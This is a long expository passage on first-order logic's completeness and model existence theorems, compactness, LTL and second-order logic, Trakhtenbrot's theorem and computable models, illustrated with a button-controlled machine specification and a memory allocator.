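- ¬θ is true when θ is not true. By assumption, this is when θ is not in Γ\*. Since Γ\* contains exactly one of θ and ¬θ, this is when ¬θ is in Γ\*.
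- θ ∧ ψ is true when θ and ψ are both true, and so when both are in Γ\*. Since Γ\* contains everything it proves, this is when θ ∧ ψ is in Γ\*.
- If ∃x φ(x) is in Γ\*, the witness sentence puts φ(c) in Γ\* for some constant c. By assumption φ(c) is true, so ∃x φ(x) is true. Conversely, if ∃x φ(x) is true, then some object satisfies φ. Every object is a constant, so φ(d) is true for some constant d and is in Γ\* by assumption. Γ\* then proves ∃x φ(x) and therefore contains it.

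The case of "not" requires completeness, and the case of "there is" requires witnesses. Γ\* contains every sentence of the original specification, so they are all true in the structure, which is therefore a model of the specification.

Several people have checked the argument by computer. One version, *Completeness of first-order logic*, written for the proof assistant Lean, follows the same steps, adding witnesses in infinitely many rounds before completing the set.

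### Constants that name the same object

The controller's specification does not use the symbol =. If a specification does, Γ\* may contain a = b for two different constants, and the structure just built would make this sentence false because a and b are different objects in it. The solution is to put a and b in the same group when a = b is in Γ\*, and to use the groups as objects instead of the constants.

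The rules for identity let us derive b = a from a = b, and a = d from a = b and b = d, so the groups do not overlap. They also let us derive W(b) from a = b and W(a), so it does not matter which member of a group we check.

Grouping can make an infinite domain finite. If a specification requires ∀x∀y (x = y), for example, there is only one moment. The construction still adds infinitely many constants, but they all fall into one group, so the model has one object. Henkin notes that no specification can force its models to be finite without =, whereas a single sentence that uses = can restrict the models to those with exactly one object, or to those with exactly three.

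### Two models of the controller

The controller's four sentences contain no constants, so the construction has to supply every moment. Let c₀ be a witness for a formula that everything satisfies, such as B(x) → B(x), so that c₀ is just some moment. S2 implies that there is a moment later than c₀, so the enlarged set proves c₀ < c₁, where c₁ is the witness for the formula c₀ < x. Likewise, c₁ < x has a witness c₂, and so on. These constants form a chain c₀ < c₁ < c₂ < …, and by transitivity each is earlier than all those after it.

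S2 also requires the machine to work. The formula cₙ < x ∧ W(x) has its own witness, dₙ, and the enlarged set proves cₙ < dₙ and W(dₙ). By S1, it also proves ¬B(dₙ).

Nothing so far determines whether the machine works at c₀, c₁, c₂, … or whether the button is down then. S1 only rules out both at once, so three possibilities remain at each moment, and the completion must settle which one holds. Lindenbaum's lemma applies to any consistent set, so we can make some of these choices before completing the set, provided it stays consistent.

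| Sentences added first | c₀ | c₁ | c₂ | c₃ | ∃t B(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∀t W(t) | Working | Working | Working | Working | false |
| B(c₀), W(c₁), B(c₂), W(c₃), … | Button down | Working | Button down | Working | true |

Both additions are consistent. The first holds in a structure where the machine works at every number and the button is never down. The second holds in the odd-and-even structure if cₙ names the number n + 1. Each leads to a complete set and so to a model of all four sentences. No renaming of the moments could turn one model into the other, because ∃t B(t) is true in only one of them.

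The specification has uncountably many completions, because every infinite sequence of choices between B and W for c₀, c₁, c₂, … is consistent with it, and different sequences lead to different complete sets. Even choosing B every time is consistent, because the machine can work at moments in between.

### Gödel's finite approximations

Gödel's own proof builds the model in finite stages. He first showed that it is enough to consider sentences in which all the "for all" quantifiers come first and all the "there is" quantifiers follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kurt Gödel* (2007) explains the rest with a sentence of the form ∀x∃y ψ(x, y), which is also the form of S2. If we leave out the two sentences about order, the controller's requirements become a single sentence:

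∀t∃u (t < u ∧ W(u) ∧ (B(t) → ¬W(t))).

Let ψ(t, u) be the part in brackets. The first approximation is ψ(x₀, x₁), the second is ψ(x₀, x₁) ∧ ψ(x₁, x₂), and each later one adds the next conjunct of this form. For each approximation, we can prove from the original sentence that some objects satisfy it. An approximation has no quantifiers, so we can check whether it is satisfiable with a truth table. If an approximation is unsatisfiable, we can refute it in propositional logic, so the original sentence is inconsistent.

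Gödel arranges the finite structures that satisfy the approximations in a tree, with each structure leading to those that extend it. Some structures are dead ends. For example, the first approximation leaves open whether the button is down at x₁, so it allows a structure in which the button is down and the machine works there. The second approximation rules out this combination, so the structure has no extension in the tree. But if every approximation is satisfiable, the tree is infinite. Since each structure has only finitely many immediate extensions, König's lemma implies that the tree has an infinite path, and the structures along this path combine into a model. No general algorithm finds the path, because a structure's extensions may continue for very many levels before they run out.

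If a sentence has no model, one of its finite approximations is already contradictory. Provers that replace quantified sentences by their instances depend on this. Leopold Löwenheim and Thoralf Skolem had used nearly the same tree before Gödel, but they had not shown that the original sentence proves each approximation, which connects the tree with derivations. In a 1967 letter, Gödel called his theorem "an almost trivial consequence" of Skolem's 1923 work. He thought logicians had missed it because they distrusted reasoning about infinite totalities.

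### Tableaux and Hintikka sets

A tableau is a method of searching for a model by breaking sentences into simpler ones. A sentence θ ∧ ψ adds both its parts to the current branch, while θ ∨ ψ splits the branch in two, one for each part. A "there is" sentence adds an instance with a new constant, and a "for all" sentence adds its instances for all the constants on the branch. A branch closes when it contains a sentence and its negation. For S1 and B(c), the instance B(c) → ¬W(c) splits the tableau into a branch with ¬B(c), which closes, and a branch with ¬W(c), which stays open. The open branch describes a model with one moment, at which the button is down and the machine is not working.

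An open branch on which every rule has been applied is a Hintikka set, and every Hintikka set has a model built from its constants. Unlike Γ\*, a Hintikka set need not decide every sentence, since it contains only those that came up in the search. This makes tableaux suitable for automation. If all branches close, the tableau is a proof of inconsistency, and if the search ends with an open branch, the engineer can read a model from it. The search does not always end; with S2, for example, the open branch is infinite. Asta Halkjær From combines Hintikka sets with Henkin's ideas in a short machine-checked proof in *A Succinct Formalization of the Completeness of First-Order Logic*.

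### Smullyan's consistency properties

The constructions so far prove the completeness of one proof system at a time. The logician Raymond Smullyan separated the construction of the model from the proof system. A consistency property is a collection of sets of sentences that meets conditions much like the tableau rules. No set in it contains both an atomic sentence and its negation. If a set contains θ ∨ ψ, then adding θ or adding ψ gives a set in the collection. If a set contains ∀x φ(x), then adding any instance φ(c) also gives a set in the collection. Similar conditions apply to the other connectives and to "there is". By the model existence theorem, every set in such a collection has a model, provided enough unused constants are available as witnesses.

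Proving a new proof system complete then only requires checking that the sets it cannot refute form a consistency property. The check also shows where a weak system fails. S1, B(c) and W(c) are consistent in the system without the rule for instances of "for all". Adding the instance B(c) → ¬W(c) makes them inconsistent, so the system fails the condition for "for all".

### Compactness

The compactness theorem states that a set of first-order sentences has a model if every finite subset of it has one. It follows from the completeness theorem. If the whole set had no model, it would be inconsistent, and a derivation of a contradiction would use only finitely many of its sentences, so that finite subset would have no model either. Gödel stated the theorem for countable sets in his 1930 article, and Anatoly Maltsev extended it to uncountable vocabularies in 1936.

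Compactness lets one prove that an infinite specification has a model without examining derivations. Suppose the specification of a network protocol has models with arbitrarily large finite numbers of computers. One can add the sentences "there are at least two computers", "there are at least three", and so on, each of which can be written with =. There is a largest number in any finite selection of these sentences, so a large enough network satisfies both the selection and the protocol. By compactness, some structure satisfies the protocol and all the added sentences, so it contains infinitely many computers. This application of Henkin's argument shows that any first-order specification that allows arbitrarily large finite networks must also allow infinite ones.

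### What kind of structure the theorem supplies

The objects in Henkin's model are constants introduced in the proof, or groups of them. Frege objected that a pair of numbers is not a point, and one could likewise object that a constant is not a moment. The domain is also countable, even if the specification was written to describe the real numbers, which are uncountable. The theorem does not establish whether a specification has a finite or computable model.

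The moments also need not form the series 0, 1, 2, …. They could instead include a main line c₀ < c₁ < c₂ < …, with the button down at each of its moments, and a side branch leading off from each cₙ. At every moment on a side branch, the button is up and the machine works. No side branch rejoins the main line. All four of the controller's sentences are true in this structure. The order is irreflexive and transitive, the machine never works while the button is down, and every moment has a later one at which the machine works.

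The construction can produce the theory of this structure as easily as any other. According to the lecture slides *The Completeness Theorem*, if every object in a structure has a name, the sentences true in the structure form a complete consistent set with witnesses. Yet on the main line, the button is held down forever and the machine never works. S2 is true at cₙ only because the machine works later on a side branch.

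## Consistent specifications with no model, or only unintended ones

An engineer can rule out the side branches in the last model by adding the sentence ∀t∀u (t < u ∨ t = u ∨ u < t), which puts all the moments on a single line. Other unintended models remain no matter which first-order sentences the engineer adds. Outside first-order logic, a consistent specification may have no model.

### A temporal specification with no model

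Let r mean that a system responds. Suppose an LTL specification contains F r, so that the system responds sooner or later, and also denies a response at every single step:

F r, ¬r, X¬r, XX¬r, XXX¬r, …

No behaviour satisfies all of these sentences, because a system that responds must do so at some step n, and the sentence with n X's rules that out. Yet nobody can derive a contradiction from them, because a derivation uses only finitely many of the sentences. Those have a model in which the system responds just after the last step they rule out, so by soundness they don't lead to a contradiction.

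In an earlier example, a consistent set had no model because a rule was missing, and restoring the rule fixed the problem. Here, adding sound rules with finitely many premises would not help. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Compactness Theorem* defines compactness for logics in general; first-order logic has this property, but LTL does not. Any logic with sound, finite derivations in which every consistent set has a model must be compact, so no system of sound, finite derivations for LTL can guarantee that every consistent set has a model.

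Henkin's proof fails here at the step that supplies a witness for F r. One can still complete the temporal set as Lindenbaum's lemma describes, and the result contains F r. In first-order logic, a new constant would name the moment of the response. LTL doesn't allow a new moment, because every moment is one of 0, 1, 2, …, and the set rules out a response at each of them.

Infinite specifications arise in practice when a program generates one requirement per step. A tester who checks the first n of the sentences above will find a model, however large n is. A similar problem arises in safety proofs. If r means "the reactor overheats", then ¬r, X¬r, XX¬r, … together imply that the reactor never overheats, but no finite derivation from them yields G¬r. The engineer needs a general premise, such as that a reactor which is not overheating at one step is not overheating at the next. LTL's induction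 axiom then gives G¬r from ¬r.

Finite LTL specifications do not have this problem. *Logic Column 11*, an article on temporal logic over finite and infinite runs, gives axioms under which every consistent formula has a model. The proof needs only a finite list of formulas, roughly the parts of the specification and their negations. Each consistent way of marking every formula on the list true or false becomes a state, so k formulas give at most 2ᵏ states. The model is a path through these states. If a state on the path contains F r and r has not yet occurred, the path continues to a state that contains r. Such a state is reachable because otherwise the axioms would prove G¬r, which contradicts F r.

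The article has separate sets of axioms for infinite runs, for finite runs, and for both together. An engineer has to know which set a tool uses. F includes the present step, so on a finite run GF w is true exactly when the machine works at the last step. A consistency proof for finite runs could therefore depend on a model in which the machine works only once, just before the run ends.

For infinite sets, one could try to make room for the missing response by lengthening time. *A Propositional Linear Time Logic with Time Flow Isomorphic to ω²* (Marinković, Ognjanović and colleagues, 2013) does this for another purpose, to describe systems whose transitions take no measurable time. Its time line consists of infinitely many copies of 0, 1, 2, …, one after another. The set above has a model on this line, in which the system responds at the start of the second copy. But the logic has an operator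 that jumps to the next copy, so its formulas can refer to every step of the longer line. If a specification also rules out a response at each of these steps, every finite part of it has a model but the whole again has none.

Marinković and colleagues make consistency and satisfiability equivalent again by allowing rules with infinitely many premises. On ordinary steps, such a rule would derive G¬r from ¬r, X¬r, XX¬r, …, making the specification inconsistent, as it should be. They also have to change Lindenbaum's construction so that when it rejects the conclusion of an infinite rule, it also rejects a particular premise. In our example, if it rejects G¬r, it must also specify a step at which the system responds, much as Henkin's construction adds a witness for an existential statement. However, a derivation may now be infinitely long, so nobody can check it line by line.

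### A second-order sentence with no model

In second-order logic, which also quantifies over sets of objects, even a single sentence can be consistent and have no model. Engineers need this logic, or something like it, to require that a message reach its destination in some finite number of hops. No set of first-order sentences can express this requirement, because first-order logic is compact.

The standard example comes from arithmetic. Second-order Peano arithmetic, PA₂, has the usual axioms for 0, adding 1, addition and multiplication, together with the induction axiom

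∀P (P(0) ∧ ∀x (P(x) → P(x + 1)) → ∀x P(x)),

where P ranges over all sets of objects in the domain. One of these sets contains just the objects that one can reach from 0 by repeatedly adding 1. It contains 0, and whenever it contains x it contains x + 1, so by the axiom it contains everything. Every model of PA₂ is therefore a copy of 0, 1, 2, ….

Gödel showed how to code derivations as numbers, so a sentence of arithmetic, ¬Con(PA₂), can state that some number codes a derivation of 0 = 1 from PA₂. If PA₂ is consistent, then by the second incompleteness theorem it does not prove Con(PA₂), so adding ¬Con(PA₂) to PA₂ gives a consistent specification. In a model of this specification, one of the numbers 0, 1, 2, … would code a derivation of 0 = 1 from PA₂. Decoding that number would give a contradiction in PA₂, which we assumed to be consistent, so the specification has no model. It has finitely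 many axioms, so joining them with "and" gives a single consistent sentence with no model.

Dean reports that Gödel outlined this argument in 1930, in the address in which he first announced the completeness theorem. (Dean's note on it seems to have lost the word "no" before "standard second-order model"; the sentence makes sense only with it.) The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Second-order and Higher-order Logic* explains that second-order logic, unlike first-order logic, cannot have a complete axiomatization. Adding sound rules would not help as long as a program could still list all the rules, because the argument would apply again to the stronger system's consistency sentence.

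### Steps that come after infinitely many others

The impossible response does have a model in first-order logic. Let R(t) mean that the system responds at time t. Take the set containing ∃t R(t), ¬R(0), ¬R(1), ¬R(2), …, and every first-order sentence true of the order of the natural numbers. Any finite part of this set is true of the natural numbers if the system responds late enough, so by compactness the whole set has a model.

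In this model the system responds at some moment c. Since c is not 0, 1, 2 or any other ordinary number, it comes after all of them. Every ordinary number except 0 has another immediately before it, and this is one of the sentences in the set, so c has a predecessor c − 1. That cannot be an ordinary number either, because c would then be the next one. The same goes for c − 2, c − 3 and so on. Time in the model begins with the ordinary steps and continues with at least one stretch that has no first or last step:

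0, 1, 2, 3, … … c − 2, c − 1, c, c + 1, c + 2, …

Logicians call c and its neighbours nonstandard elements.

The controller's specification also has a model on this time line. The button is down at every ordinary step, and at every nonstandard step it is up and the machine works. S1 is true, and S2 is true because every step, ordinary or not, has a later one among c, c + 1, c + 2, …. The order is irreflexive and transitive, and it satisfies the new sentence requiring all steps to lie on a single line. But the machine never works at an ordinary step, so someone waiting by it would never see it work.

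The engineer could exclude this particular structure by adding induction axioms for B, since the steps with the button down include 0 and the successor of each such step, but not c. Yet even with induction axioms for every formula, compactness gives other models in which the machine does not work at any ordinary step. *Tennenbaum's Theorem* states Robinson's overspill lemma for Peano arithmetic (PA): if a formula is true of every ordinary number in a nonstandard model of PA, it is also true of some nonstandard number. With induction axioms that cover W, the lemma applies to "the machine has not worked before x", so in these models the machine stays idle through all the ordinary steps and some way into the nonstandard ones. No formula picks out exactly the ordinary steps, so the engineer cannot write a first-order requirement that the machine start during them.

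PA has nonstandard models for the same reason. *Two Models of Consistency*, by Artemov, sets out PA's induction as an infinite series of axioms, one for each formula φ(x). These axioms cover only the sets that formulas define, whereas the single induction axiom of PA₂ covers all sets. If PA is consistent, so is PA with ¬Con(PA) added, and this time the completeness theorem supplies a model. In that model, some element d satisfies the formula for "x codes a derivation of 0 = 1 from PA". For each ordinary number, PA proves by a finite calculation that the number is not such a code, so d is nonstandard. The "derivation" d codes has infinitely many symbols, so it is not an actual derivation.

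A consistent specification with only unintended models can mislead someone who verifies programs. A program that searches all derivations from PA and halts when it finds one of 0 = 1 will run forever if PA is consistent. But the specification PA + ¬Con(PA) is then also consistent, and one can prove from it that the program halts. In its models, the program halts after a nonstandard number of steps.

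### Henkin's general semantics

Henkin regained the model existence theorem for second-order logic by changing what counts as a model. Under the standard semantics, "for every set" means every subset of the domain. Under his general semantics, it means every set in a collection that belongs to the structure, which may omit some subsets but must include every one that a formula defines. We can then treat these sets as a second kind of object, linked to the elements of the domain by a membership relation. This lets us treat the structure as first-order and apply the completeness theorem.

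PA₂ with ¬Con(PA₂) therefore has a general model. Its numbers include nonstandard ones, and its collection of sets leaves out the set of ordinary numbers, because including that set would make the induction axiom false.

But once general models are allowed, second-order axioms no longer characterise structures up to isomorphism. PA₂ has models that are not isomorphic copies of 0, 1, 2, …, and the second-order axioms for the real numbers have countable models. A general model can also satisfy the requirement that a message arrive after finitely many hops even if the number of hops is nonstandard, and so not actually finite.

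In *Second Order Logic or Set Theory?*, Väänänen analyses what remains, which he calls internal categoricity. Within one general model, any two number systems that satisfy PA₂ are copies of each other. So two engineers who work with the same collection of sets will agree on which numbers of hops are finite, although both may count nonstandard numbers as finite. Väänänen finds the same property in set theory and concludes that it is very hard to see a real difference between second-order logic and set theory as foundations for mathematics.

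Whether to accept this tradeoff depends on whether "for every set" has one fixed meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the standard semantics as taking certain mathematical concepts for granted, and the general semantics as assuming much less. This is a weak reason for engineers to prefer general semantics, because they already rely on the concept of a finite number when they call a specification consistent, since a derivation is finite by definition.

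General semantics and infinite rules both make consistency equivalent to satisfiability again, but infinite rules are better at detecting impossible demands. If a specification requires a system to respond eventually but forbids a response at step 1, at step 2, and so on, an infinite rule lets us derive a contradiction. General semantics instead provides a model in which the response comes after every finite step.

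### Frege's omnipotent being

Frege's objection to Hilbert applies even to models without nonstandard elements. In a letter, he asked Hilbert to suppose that the propositions "A is an intelligent being", "A is omnipresent" and "A is omnipotent", together with all their consequences, did not contradict one another. Frege did not think one could infer from this that such a being exists.

In first-order form, the propositions are I(a), P(a) and O(a). They are consistent, so they have a model. For example, the domain can contain only the number 17, with a naming it and all three predicates true of it. Henkin's construction gives another model, in which the being is the constant a itself. In both models it is true that something is intelligent, omnipresent and omnipotent, although a number or a letter cannot act.

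Adding axioms would not answer the objection. In the nightmare example, a missing sentence hid a contradiction. Here one could add that an omnipresent being is at every place and that an omnipotent being can move every object, but as long as the enlarged set is consistent, it again has a model made of constants.

Hilbert wrote to Frege in 1899 that one could take his points to be any system of things, such as "love, law, chimney-sweep". If the axioms hold of these things, so do the theorems. He did not think that axioms describe things whose nature we already know. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Frege-Hilbert Controversy*, Frege explained better than Hilbert how such axioms work as definitions. Together, they define a relation between the items their terms stand for. For the controller, these items are a domain of moments, an order <, and two sets B and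 W. A model is any choice of these four that makes the sentences true.

One of Hilbert's own examples shows that consistent axioms may describe a system other than the intended one. He told Frege that the existence of a root is proven once one can add "Every equation has a root" to the other axioms of arithmetic without contradiction. Dean points out that the sentence is false of the real numbers, and that its consistency comes from the complex numbers. A mathematician may welcome the larger number system, but it doesn't help an engineer whose equation for the length of a beam reduces to x² = −1, because no beam has an imaginary length.

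Hilbert later came closer to Frege. In 1925 he said that Euclidean geometry is consistent but that this does not imply that it applies to reality. In a note from about the same time, Bernays wrote that existence no longer equals consistency once consistency proofs do not exhibit objects. Dean thinks that Gödel's completeness theorem at least calls this into question, since a consistency proof for first-order axioms does guarantee a model. Such a model would not have satisfied Frege, who wanted the objects that the words in the axioms refer to.

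Hilbert and Frege are each right about some uses of specifications. Hilbert's view suits the test for redundant requirements, where any structure can serve as a counterexample. It also suits many software interfaces. If a programmer specifies a stack by requiring that adding an item and then removing it restores the earlier stack, any data structure that does this is acceptable. Frege's view suits the controller once someone installs it in a factory. B then refers to a particular button and W to a particular machine, and a model in which they are sets of numbers does not stop the machine.

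### Checking the symbols with a fixed meaning

Most specifications contain symbols of both kinds. Before relying on a model, an engineer should therefore decide, for each symbol, whether anything that fits the axioms will do or whether the symbol already has a meaning. For a controller with an internal counter, the list might look like this:

| Symbol | Fixed meaning | How a model can depart from it | What to check |
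|---|---|---|---|
| t < u | The order of the steps 0, 1, 2, … | Side branches or nonstandard steps | Whether every step has only finitely many steps before it |
| "For every set" | All subsets of the domain | Some subsets are missing | Whether the tool's completeness theorem assumes general semantics |
| B and W | This button and this machine | Sets of numbers or constants | Whether the signals in the circuit come from the button and reach the motor |
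| The counter's values | None | Not applicable | Only whether the counter satisfies its axioms |

The check for B and W takes place outside logic. This check is harder for a predicate such as "harm" in a deployed system, where there may be no wire to trace.

An engineer can often set a deadline to exclude a response that comes only after all the ordinary steps 0, 1, 2, …. Suppose the specification requires a response by step 100 and states that the only steps up to 100 are 0, 1, 2, …, 100. Adding ¬R(0), ¬R(1), ¬R(2), … then produces a contradiction, because the first 101 of these sentences rule out a response at every step up to the deadline. If the specification with the deadline is consistent, it has a model, and in every model the response comes at one of those 101 steps. A deadline is a stronger requirement than "eventually", so the engineer has to decide whether to impose it. It also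 makes the requirement testable, because a system that has not responded by step 100 has violated it, whereas no finite wait can show that a system will never respond.

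## Whether the model can be finite or computable

A specification can have exactly the model that its authors meant and still describe nothing that anyone can build, because the model has infinitely many objects or because no algorithm can decide its relations. The first problem can arise with a memory allocator, the part of an operating system that hands out memory addresses to programs. Suppose its specification uses the name 0 for the first address and a function, next, and has three requirements:

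- M1: every address has a next address.
- M2: no two addresses have the same next address, or ∀x∀y (next(x) = next(y) → x = y).
- M3: 0 is not the next address of any address, or ∀x next(x) ≠ 0.

M1 needs no sentence of its own in first-order logic, because a function symbol has a value for every object.

The specification is consistent, since the natural numbers with next(x) = x + 1 are a model, but no finite memory satisfies it. Suppose the memory has 2⁶⁴ addresses, as many as 64 bits can distinguish. M1 gives each address a next address, M2 makes these next addresses all different, and M3 excludes 0 from them. The 2⁶⁴ next addresses would then have to fit among only 2⁶⁴ − 1 addresses, which is impossible by the pigeonhole principle. The same argument rules out every other finite number of addresses. Mathematicians call a set Dedekind-infinite if some function maps it into itself without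 repeating a value and without reaching every member. *HOL in HOL* (2026), a machine-checked treatment of higher-order logic, uses this definition.

Any two of the three requirements have a finite model. Without M3, the addresses can wrap round, with 0 after 2⁶⁴ − 1. Without M2, the last address can be its own next address, and without M1 it doesn't need a next address. The engineer has to decide which requirement to give up. Database designers can make the same mistake. SHACL is a language for stating constraints on data, and *SHACL Satisfiability and Containment (Extended Paper)* (2020) shows how to write a SHACL constraint that only an infinite set of data could satisfy.

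### Infinite models and finite machines

The controller's specification also has only infinite models, because S2 requires every moment to have a later one. Yet the rule "run the machine exactly when the button is up" needs no memory, so a single inverter circuit, which has one state, can carry it out. If someone presses the button at every odd step, the circuit produces the odd-and-even behaviour for as long as it runs.

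The objects in the controller's model are moments in the machine's history, and a finite machine can have an endless history. Similarly, a finite graph of states is enough to generate the infinite behaviour described by a finite LTL specification. The objects in the allocator's model, however, are parts of the machine. An infinite model therefore rules out a finite machine only if its objects are the machine's states or storage. If a new requirement made the controller record every moment at which it had worked, the records would take up storage, and no finite controller could meet S2 for ever.

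### Trakhtenbrot's theorem

A consistent specification may have no finite model. Trakhtenbrot's theorem of 1950 states that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary first-order sentence has one.

The usual proof translates each program into a sentence that describes a run of that program, with its time steps and memory cells as objects. The sentence's finite models correspond to runs that end, so an algorithm that decides whether a sentence has a finite model would solve the halting problem. Kirst and Larchey-Wendling (2021), in *Trakhtenbrot's Theorem in Coq*, give a machine-checked proof that starts from the Post correspondence problem. This puzzle gives a list of cards, each with one string on top and another below, and asks whether they can be laid in a row, with repeats allowed, so that the top and bottom spell the same string. With the cards 0/01 and 11/1, the row 0/01, 11/1 is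 a solution, because both lines read 011. Checking a given row is easy, but no algorithm decides whether a solution exists, because one cannot compute in advance how long a row to try. Their proof turns each list of cards into a sentence that has a finite model exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

They also show that a single two-place relation in the language, such as <, is enough to make the problem undecidable, but that an algorithm can decide it if the language has only one-argument predicates and functions.

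The usual first-order rules do not guarantee that a consistent sentence has a finite model, as the allocator shows. Trakhtenbrot's theorem implies that no other proof system can guarantee this if a program can list its derivations and it is sound, meaning that it never refutes a sentence with a finite model. Suppose there were such a system. For any sentence φ, we could run a finite model finder alongside a program that lists the system's derivations. The finder would eventually produce a model if φ had a finite one, and otherwise the program would eventually list a refutation of φ. We could therefore decide whether any sentence has a finite model, which is impossible by Trakhtenbrot's theorem. Gurevich (2023), in *The umbilical cord of finite model theory*, draws the equivalent conclusion that no calculus proves exactly the sentences that are true in all finite structures.

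The reason is simpler for infinite specifications. Take the sentences "there are at least n objects" for every n. Any finite part of this set has a finite model, and *HOL in HOL* uses this to prove the set consistent without forming an infinite structure. The whole set has no finite model, but adding sound rules with finitely many premises would not help derive a contradiction from it, just as it did not help in LTL. Unlike in LTL, finite specifications in first-order logic have the problem too, because Trakhtenbrot's theorem applies even to a single sentence.

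In 1953 Trakhtenbrot proved the stronger result that no program can answer "yes" for every sentence with a finite model and "no" for every sentence with no model, even if its answers for sentences that have only infinite models, such as the allocator's, don't matter. Restricting the syntax does not help unless it reduces what one can express. According to *An Extension of Trakhtenbrot's Theorem* (2021), the problem is still as hard as the halting problem in any computable fragment that can express everything first-order logic can about finite structures and lets one combine sentences with "and".

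A program can still check whether any given sentence is true in one given finite structure. This matters for the claims about AI safety that Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, draws from the theorem.

### What a bounded model finder shows

If a model finder tries every domain up to size n without success, the specification has no model with n or fewer objects, but it may have a larger one. No program can compute, for every specification, a size at which the search can safely stop. If one could, we could decide whether any sentence has a finite model by searching up to that size, and this problem is undecidable. Computable bounds are available only for restricted classes of sentences, such as the Bernays–Schönfinkel class.

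A tool can sometimes rule out model sizes without searching them. *Finding Finite Models in Multi-Sorted First Order Logic* (2016) gives an example with three kinds of object, the first of which has five members with distinct names. A function f maps the first kind into the second without repeating a value and misses at least one object, so the second kind must have more members than the first. A function g maps the second kind into the third without repeating a value, so the third must have at least as many members as the second. The smallest possible sizes are therefore 5, 6 and 6. This reasoning eliminates 9 of the 15 combinations of sizes that the search would otherwise have tried. Applied to the allocator, the same reasoning requires the number of addresses to be smaller than itself, so no finite model exists. An earlier tool, Infinox, looks for proofs of this kind. By Trakhtenbrot's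 theorem, no such tool can find a proof for every specification that has no finite model.

The problem is most common when engineers try to verify a system. To test whether a property follows from a specification, they search for a counterexample, which is a model of the specification in which the property is false. *Proving Program Properties as First-Order Satisfiability* (2018) points out that the model finder Mace4 builds only finite structures, which can be a drawback. For example, the claim that a linear order with a first element also has a last one is false of 0, 1, 2, …, so a prover can't derive it from the axioms of order. But it is true of every finite order, so a finite model finder can't refute it. According to *Bounded Quantifier Instantiation for Checking Inductive Invariants*, solvers typically answer "unknown" or time out in such cases. The paper suggests using only a limited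 number of instances of each "for all" sentence, which produces a series of growing finite structures. Such a series does not prove that an infinite counterexample exists, but it can give the user a hint of what is wrong.

### Finite descriptions of infinite models

Some infinite models have a short description that a program can find and check. *Decidability Results for Fragments of First-Order Logic via a Symbolic Model Property* (Elad and Shoham, 2026) studies such descriptions, called symbolic structures. A symbolic structure has finitely many nodes, each standing for a possibly infinite set of integers or strings. Formulas describe the relations, and terms such as x + 1 describe the functions.

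The allocator needs a single node, which stands for all integers x ≥ 0. The name 0 stands for the integer 0, and next(x) becomes x + 1. Substituting these definitions into M2 and M3 gives two statements about integers:

- For all x, y ≥ 0, if x + 1 = y + 1, then x = y.
- For all x ≥ 0, x + 1 ≠ 0.

An algorithm can decide any first-order statement about the integers that uses only addition and order. It confirms both of these, so the program has verified an infinite model in finite time. The algorithm can check the odd-and-even model of the controller in the same way if B(x) is replaced by ∃y (x = y + y + 1) and W(x) by ∃y (x = y + y).

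A program can list symbolic structures and check each one, but some satisfiable sentences have no symbolic model, so the search may never end. Elad and Shoham identify classes in which every satisfiable sentence has a symbolic model. In these classes, objects of one kind are ordered, and functions may map from this kind to itself under certain restrictions. Some of the sentences have only infinite models, but the classes are decidable because, for each sentence, either a prover eventually refutes it or the search eventually finds a symbolic model.

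### Models by trial and error

A symbolic structure over the integers is a computable model, meaning that its objects can be natural numbers and an algorithm can decide its relations and calculate its functions. Henkin's construction doesn't always produce a computable model, because it relies on consistency checks that no program can always carry out. In 1939 Bernays limited how far from computable the model has to be by proving that every finite consistent set of first-order sentences has a model whose objects are natural numbers and whose relations can be defined in the language of arithmetic.

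Dean describes how later logicians sharpened this arithmetized completeness theorem. They showed that if a program can list the axioms of a consistent theory, the theory has a model whose relations are Δ⁰₂. A relation is Δ⁰₂ if it has one definition of the form "there is a y such that for all z …" and another of the form "for all y there is a z such that …", where an algorithm can check the part after the quantifiers. Equivalently, a program can determine by trial and error whether the relation holds for any given elements. It outputs a guess, may change it finitely many times, and ends with the correct answer, but it does not indicate when a guess is final. Logicians therefore also call such relations limit computable.

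Pakhomov (2022), in *How to escape Tennenbaum's theorem*, writes out such guesses for Lindenbaum's construction. At stage j, the program searches for each contradiction for only j steps and treats a set of sentences as consistent if it has found nothing by then. Suppose the first two sentences on the controller's list are:

- σ₀: at some moment the button is down and the machine works.
- σ₁: the button is never down.

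σ₀ contradicts S1, and σ₁ contradicts σ₀. Suppose the program needs 40 steps to find the first contradiction and 20 to find the second. Its guesses then develop as follows:

| Steps of search | σ₀ | σ₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 | true | true |
| 20 to 39 | true | false |
| 40 or more | false | true |

At step 40 the program rejects σ₀. It had rejected σ₁ only because it had accepted σ₀, so it accepts σ₁ again. Each revision changes some guess from true to false and can restore only guesses later in the list. The guesses for the first n sentences can therefore change at most 2ⁿ − 1 times. The final guesses determine Henkin's model.

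Since the procedure guesses whether each sentence is true, it settles all questions of truth in the model, not only those about the basic relations. Dean points out that this holds even for a set theory that proves that uncountable sets exist, provided the theory is consistent. But the method is no substitute for an algorithm, because a controller that used it might start the machine on a guess and withdraw the guess an hour later.

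### A specification with no computable model

Bernays asked whether every consistent first-order formula has a computable model, and conjectured that the answer was no. We can confirm this for infinite specifications by extending the allocator's. Number all computer programs 0, 1, 2, …, write k for the address that we reach from 0 by applying next k times, and add a predicate L. For each program k that halts when run with its own number as input, add a requirement:

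- If the output is 1, require L(k).
- If the output is 0, require ¬L(k).

Programs that never halt, or halt with some other output, add no requirement. A program can list all the requirements by running more and more programs for more and more steps. The specification is consistent because it has a model in which L holds for exactly the programs that output 1.

Suppose the specification had a computable model. We could then write a program that, given k, outputs 0 if L(k) is true and 1 if it is false. Let d be this program's number. If L(d) is true, program d outputs 0 when run on d, so the specification requires ¬L(d). If L(d) is false, it outputs 1, so the specification requires L(d). Both cases are contradictory, so no model is computable.

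In 1950, Kleene presented the cause of the difficulty as a tree. Level n contains every way of making L(0), …, L(n − 1) true or false that violates none of the requirements discovered in the first n steps. A program can compute any level. The tree is infinite because the correct labels appear at every level, and every infinite path through it gives an L that satisfies the whole specification. Since no computable L does this, the tree has no computable infinite path, even though the tree itself is computable. Following a path requires labeling programs that are still running. If one of them later halts with an output that contradicts its label, the path ends, perhaps after a million levels.

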